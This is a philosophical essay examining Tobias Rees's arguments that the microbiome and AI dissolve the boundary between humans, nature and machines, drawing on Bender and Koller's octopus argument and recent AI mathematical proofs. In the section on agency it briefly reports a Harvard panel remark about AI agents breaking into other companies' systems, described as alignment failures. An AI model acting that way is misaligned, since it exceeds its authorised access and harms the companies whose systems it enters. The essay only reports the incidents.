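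The link between gut microbes and autism is more contentious. Mitchell, Dahly and Bishop (2026), in *Conceptual and methodological flaws undermine claims of a link*, reviewed the observational studies, mouse experiments and clinical trials and found no good evidence that gut microbes contribute to autism. The most cited comparisons had only 7 to 43 people per group, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Link between gut microbiome and autism not backed by science, researchers say* (2025). Differences between the groups tended to vanish once researchers accounted for diet, which autism may affect. In DeMarco's *Criticism of Autism-Gut Microbiome Research Sparks Pushback*, microbiome researchers objected that they were looking for treatments and had not claimed that microbes cause autism. They pointed to a placebo-controlled trial in which a bacterial strain improved children's social behaviour.

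One experiment comes closer to what Rees needs, because it tested a decision that involves reasoning about fairness. In *Impact of the gut microbiome composition on social decision-making*, Falkenstein, Simon and colleagues (2024) gave 51 people a supplement of bacteria and fibre for seven weeks and gave 50 others a placebo. The participants played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. After taking the supplement, people refused more of the offers that gave them 30 to 40% of the money. Despite random assignment, the two groups had differed from the start, so part of the change may be a drift back towards the average.

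Even if the effect is real, it doesn't make the bacteria part of the self. Falkenstein and colleagues cite an earlier study in which changing the balance of carbohydrate and protein in people's breakfast had a similar effect on their decisions, and breakfast is not part of anyone's self. In both cases, the participants still understood the offer and could have explained why they refused it.

### Viruses and made-to-order organisms

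In the Microbiocene essay, Rees extended the argument from bacteria to viruses. About 8% of human DNA comes from viruses, and viruses keep bacterial populations in check in the human gut much as they do in ponds. He concluded that humans are "ponds among ponds". He also argued that, for COVID-19, humans are just one more host. But being vulnerable to the same virus as bats doesn't make humans like bats in other respects, and humans were the only hosts to sequence the virus's genome.

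Rees also draws a political lesson from biology. Nationalists have long compared the state to an immune system that expels foreigners, and he objects that real immune systems rely on foreign bacteria. He is right that the comparison rests on outdated biology, but immunology, old or new, is not a basis for deciding whom a country should admit.

Rees might say that all these objections take him too literally. He told Timofejev that he was opening up new ways of being human, not making claims about what exists. But he made such claims in the same interview, when he said that "we're not more than nature at all", and two months earlier, when he wrote that nature is "all there is". If he withdrew them, he could still draw suggestive images from microbiome research, but he could no longer use it to show that the old concept is untenable.

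His remarks on synthetic biology concern a different boundary, between the natural and the technical. In *Weekend Roundup*, Gardels quotes him as saying that people will soon build beings "that are natural but do not exist in nature". Rees explained the idea to Timofejev by citing the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy's thought that existing life forms are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If an engineer makes one of the others, it is a technical product but also as natural as any other organism. Rees adds that bacteria invented CRISPR long before humans used it.

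This blurs the line between nature and technology, although farmers had already blurred it by breeding wheat and dogs. It blurs the line between humans and nature much less. Bacteria evolved CRISPR as a defence against viruses, but people worked out how to use it to rewrite the genes of other species. If anything, the ability to design new organisms makes humans look more exceptional.

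## Does AI undo the line between humans and machines?

Microbes bear on what humans are made of. AI is better evidence for Rees, because the modern concept of the human also includes a claim about what nothing else can do, and a single counterexample would refute that. The argument of Rees's *Daedalus* essay comes down to this:

1. The modern concept of the human requires that only humans have language and reason.
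2. Large language models have language and reason.
3. So the modern concept of the human fails.

The conclusion follows if "language" means the same thing in both premises. Descartes did not count a parrot's words as language. So GPT-3 refutes the modern concept only if it has language in his more demanding sense, which requires thought behind the words.

### Language without a speaker

Rees supports the second premise with structuralism, which goes back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. Saussure distinguished *parole*, what people say on particular occasions, from *langue*, the system of signs that makes speaking possible. People are born into this system, and linguists can study it without asking who is speaking or why. Rees thinks GPT-3 puts this idea into practice. Training adjusts a neural network until it predicts the next word well. The network picks up the regularities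 of the language and can then produce new text without a human speaker. Rees calls this an experimental test of two structuralist premises, that language is a system and that the speaker is incidental.

For Saussure, a sign has two sides, a form (the signifier) and a concept (the signified). Rees mixes up the French words for them, which matters because his critics' objection depends on the difference. GPT-3's training data contain only the forms. Calling the network structuralist is a helpful comparison, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of whether a network can recover the concepts from the forms. Rees also says that Saussure separated language from the human, but Saussure separated it only from the individual, since he thought that a language exists completely only in a community of speakers.

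Rees then widens the concept of language to include whale clicks, the signals between trees and fungi, and quorum sensing, the chemical signalling by which bacteria detect how many of them are nearby. This makes the second premise easy to accept, but the first no longer holds. Descartes never denied that animals give signals. In the passage Rees quotes, Descartes warns against confusing speech with the natural movements that express passions, which he thought both animals and machines could produce. If quorum sensing is language, bacteria had language long before humans existed, and refuting the modern concept doesn't require GPT-3.

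### A map of words

In his 2025 interview with Gardels, Rees explained what a model learns in terms of latent space, the many-dimensional map of relations that forms in training. A toy version needs only two dimensions. Suppose someone goes through a small pile of texts and counts how often three words appear near "drink" and near "nail":

| Word | Near "drink" | Near "nail" |
| --- | --- | --- |
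| coffee | 9 | 1 |
| tea | 6 | 1 |
| hammer | 1 | 7 |

If the two counts are used as coordinates, each word is a point on a graph. Coffee and tea are 3 units apart. Coffee and hammer are √(8² + 6²) = 10 units apart, and tea and hammer are about 7.8 units apart. The two drinks are close together and the tool is far away, although nobody told the computer what a drink or a tool is.

A large language model starts with arbitrary coordinates for each word, rather than a table of counts, and training changes them until they help to predict the next word. The layers of the network then move each word according to its neighbours, so "bank" ends up in a different place in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

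Rees says that real latent spaces have tens of thousands of dimensions and, in the latest models, perhaps millions. The University of Freiburg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report on his October lecture, gives the figure only as "millions". OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 12,288. The lower figure is about right for GPT-3, but the higher one is doubtful. In a network of this design, the number of adjustable parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of dimensions. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and a version with a million dimensions and the same number of layers would need more than a thousand trillion. Adding up the dimensions of all 96 layers gives 1.2 million, but that counts the same space 96 times.

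Rees says that AI's latent spaces differ in kind from the brain's because of their "far greater dimensional scope". But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so if the activity of each neuron counts as a dimension, the brain has far more dimensions than GPT-3. AI may well find patterns that people miss, but the number of dimensions doesn't explain this well.

### Learning, agency and in-betweenness

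By 2025, Rees had extended his argument beyond language. He contrasted deep learning with symbolic AI, which was dominant from the 1950s to the early 2000s. In symbolic AI, engineers stored knowledge as symbols and wrote rules for deriving answers from them, so a system failed on cases its rules did not cover. A deep learning system learns patterns itself and can answer questions that nobody anticipated. Rees concludes that such systems are no longer closed and deterministic.

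Rees's point is that engineers did not put the answers into these systems. "Deterministic" is the wrong word for making it, since a neural network with the same parameters, input and random numbers computes the same output, like any other program. Programs that learn are also older than he suggests. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program that learned to play better than he did. But it could only play draughts, and the range of what today's systems learn is new.

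Rees also thinks these systems have "a nascent sense of truth", because truths fit a consistent pattern while every error is different. But people often make the same error. Many have wrongly written that Napoleon was unusually short, and a system that took consistency for truth would count that claim as true.

Rees is more convincing when he says that AI has agency without life or an inner self. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence at Berkman Klein* (2026) reports that Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback programme at Anthropic, spoke at a Harvard panel in September 2026 about recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. He described them as failures of alignment, meaning that the agents did what their makers did not want. You don't have to decide whether the agents were conscious to see that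 they did something. Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" in *Leviathan*, and companies sign contracts without having inner lives, but living people act for states and companies, and nobody was acting for these agents.

Rees infers from this that AI is in between thinking beings and machines. That follows only if a machine is by definition something that cannot think. If a machine is a device that people build and that works by physical causes, then AI is entirely a machine, and some machines can reason. La Mettrie would readily have said so in 1747. Rees says that AI leads us into "a terrain for which we have no words", but on this view "machine" is still the right word, and people were wrong about what it could apply to.

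### The octopus

The best-known objection to the second premise comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whose paper *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) appeared before GPT-3 became famous. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. By form they mean anything observable, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use *e* to evoke. Understanding *e* means working out *i*. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, so a system that sees only expressions has no way to learn which intents belong to them.

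In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages the small talk, and when the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" But it has never seen a coconut or a rope and could not build the catapult. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can make out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to say. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

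Today's models would give her sensible advice, which counts against the story's prediction. Bender and Koller expected the octopus's replies to diverge eventually from those of someone who knows the world, however many messages it had read. They allowed that a system trained on enough text might score well on tests. But they thought that because people keep finding new things to say, a system that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many responses.

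Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested whether models can go beyond familiar patterns in this way. Bender and her co-authors use "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues described the rules of invented languages to several models, including GPT-4o, without giving examples of correct output. They chose rules that often made the right answer an unlikely string of words. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form abstractions from the meaning of instructions, but they don't claim human-equivalent understanding.

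None of this affects Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. As *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out, on that definition a translation system could have a rich internal model of the world and still have no access to meaning, if it built that model from language alone. Other definitions are less strict. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents the thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A model trained on text has never observed Venus, but it could still capture something like the difference between the two phrases.

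Some evidence suggests that text carries more information about the world than the octopus story implies. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a simple linear transformation can map word positions learned from text onto positions that a separate model learned from images, closely enough to find the right visual concept for a word. The octopus's map of "coconut", "rope" and "mango" may therefore have much the same shape as the islanders' map of the things themselves. But the octopus still couldn't match the two maps, because it has no pictures.

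### Is this idea of meaning only a century old?

Rees replies that the objection rests on Cassirer's picture of humans as makers of meaning, which is little more than a century old and so is not a timeless truth. He doesn't address the octopus thought experiment itself.

A recent concept can describe something that was always there, as the concept of oxygen does. Rees is also in a weak position to criticize an idea for being recent, since he draws on Saussure's theory, and the book that made it famous came out in 1916.

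Rees also gets the dating wrong. Bender and Koller say that words convey what a speaker has in mind, not that humans invent meaning in an empty universe. Rees quotes Hobbes saying that a name, spoken to others, can be a sign of "what thought the speaker had", which is very nearly their definition. The passage Rees quotes from Aristotle, in which words stand for experiences of things, also connects language to something outside it.

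Rees's most serious mistake is to read the objection as excluding all non-humans. He writes that, for Bender, non-humans have "a priori no way to learn meaning", but in the original the subject of that phrase is "a system trained only on form". The octopus fails because it can't see the islands, and a human at the other end of the cable who had never learned English would be just as stuck. Bender and Koller make this point with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. They also accept that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its text came with photographs or records of interaction. Rees sums up their view as "Here the human, there everything else." That may be true of some critics of GPT-3, but Bender and Koller's argument doesn't exclude machines with the right training data.

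### After GPT-3

Many machines now have such data. Unlike GPT-3, the leading models learn from images as well as text. They also learn by acting, for instance by writing a program, running it and seeing whether it works. Another of Bender and Koller's examples is a model that has read all the Java code on the website GitHub but has never seen what a program does when it runs. They said that such a model could not learn to execute a program, though they granted that worked examples of inputs and outputs would give it partial grounding. Training by acting supplies many such examples. So their argument no longer rules out that the best models understand some of what they say, though this doesn't show that they do.

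The case for reason is stronger. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), the proof took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct.

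The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the claimed proof under the headline "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, but he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Golden (2026) in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich told Golden that he did not yet understand the proof, written versions of which ran to more than 250,000 pages. It may be that either Claude understands it or nobody does yet, which is difficult for anyone who wants to reserve understanding for humans.

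The octopus's lack of experience with the things words refer to also matters least in mathematics, since proving a theorem about primes doesn't require having seen any physical object. So although the proofs are excellent evidence of reasoning, they are only weak evidence that models grasp what words refer to.

Current models pass Descartes's speech test, because they reply to the meaning of nearly anything people say to them. His other test was acting well in every situation. He thought this would take a separate arrangement of parts for each action, but he was wrong, since GPT-3 already used the same parameters to translate, summarise and write code. However, he meant all the situations of life, including those that require a body, and no machine can yet handle as many of these as an ordinary person can.

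Neither test settles whether a machine is conscious. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" made the problem famous, is sure that today's AI systems are not conscious, according to *What is it like to be Thomas Nagel?* (Larkin, 2026). If he is right, there is still a large difference between humans and machines, and solving open problems in mathematics would not remove it.

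### What is left for humans

The Harvard panel partly debated where this difference lies. Kernion's opponent, Ken Archer, a product lead in responsible AI at Microsoft, put the probability of artificial general intelligence at zero. *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (Boles, 2026) reports that Archer appealed to Heidegger's idea of thrownness, the experience of finding oneself in a world that was already there. Archer thought that only humans have this experience and put it into words, and that it allows them to adapt.

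Kernion denied that human minds differ in kind from those of monkeys or reptiles, and said that he had always liked the idea of the mind as a computer. But he was comparing humans with other animals, and he was more cautious about language models. He said they are "born anew in every context window", the stretch of text that a model can process at one time, and that this makes them "very much unlike us". His description sounds like thrownness, since the model arrives in the middle of a situation it did not choose, speaking a language that others made. Archer would need to say what the model lacks, and the natural answer is that nothing is at stake for it. That is a claim about the model's inner life, and the model's ability to adapt cannot show whether it is true.

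Rees also told Gardels that human intelligence has a dimension AI seems to lack, the need to live a human life. However smart AI is, he argued, it cannot be smart *for* him, because he still has to have his own experiences and insights. He imagines an AI on a person's own devices that reads their messages and shows them the patterns in their thinking, but the person would still have to decide which patterns to break.

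Part of this separates me from other people as much as from machines, since my neighbour can't have my insights for me either. The rest does separate humans from machines. Rees says humans navigate the world by means of an inner world, and he doubts that AI has interiority in the usual sense. Yet in the same interview he defined the old distinction as one between beings with intelligence "and, thus, with interiority" and machines with neither. AI has shown that intelligence doesn't imply interiority, which is a real discovery, but on his own account humans still have interiority and machines still don't.

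Rees's Freiburg lecture restored even more of the line between humans and machines. According to the University of Freiburg, he argued that if AI is "meaningless per se", Europe must create the spaces in which meaning arises, and humans have the task of filling them together with AI. Three years earlier, he had described GPT-3's critics as believing that things have no meaning in themselves and that only humans can give it to them, and had argued that this belief was a product of its time. He may have meant something different in Freiburg, that AI has no purpose or significance until people find one for it. That would be consistent with models understanding language, but it is also true of tools such as hammers, and Rees has always insisted that AI is not a tool.
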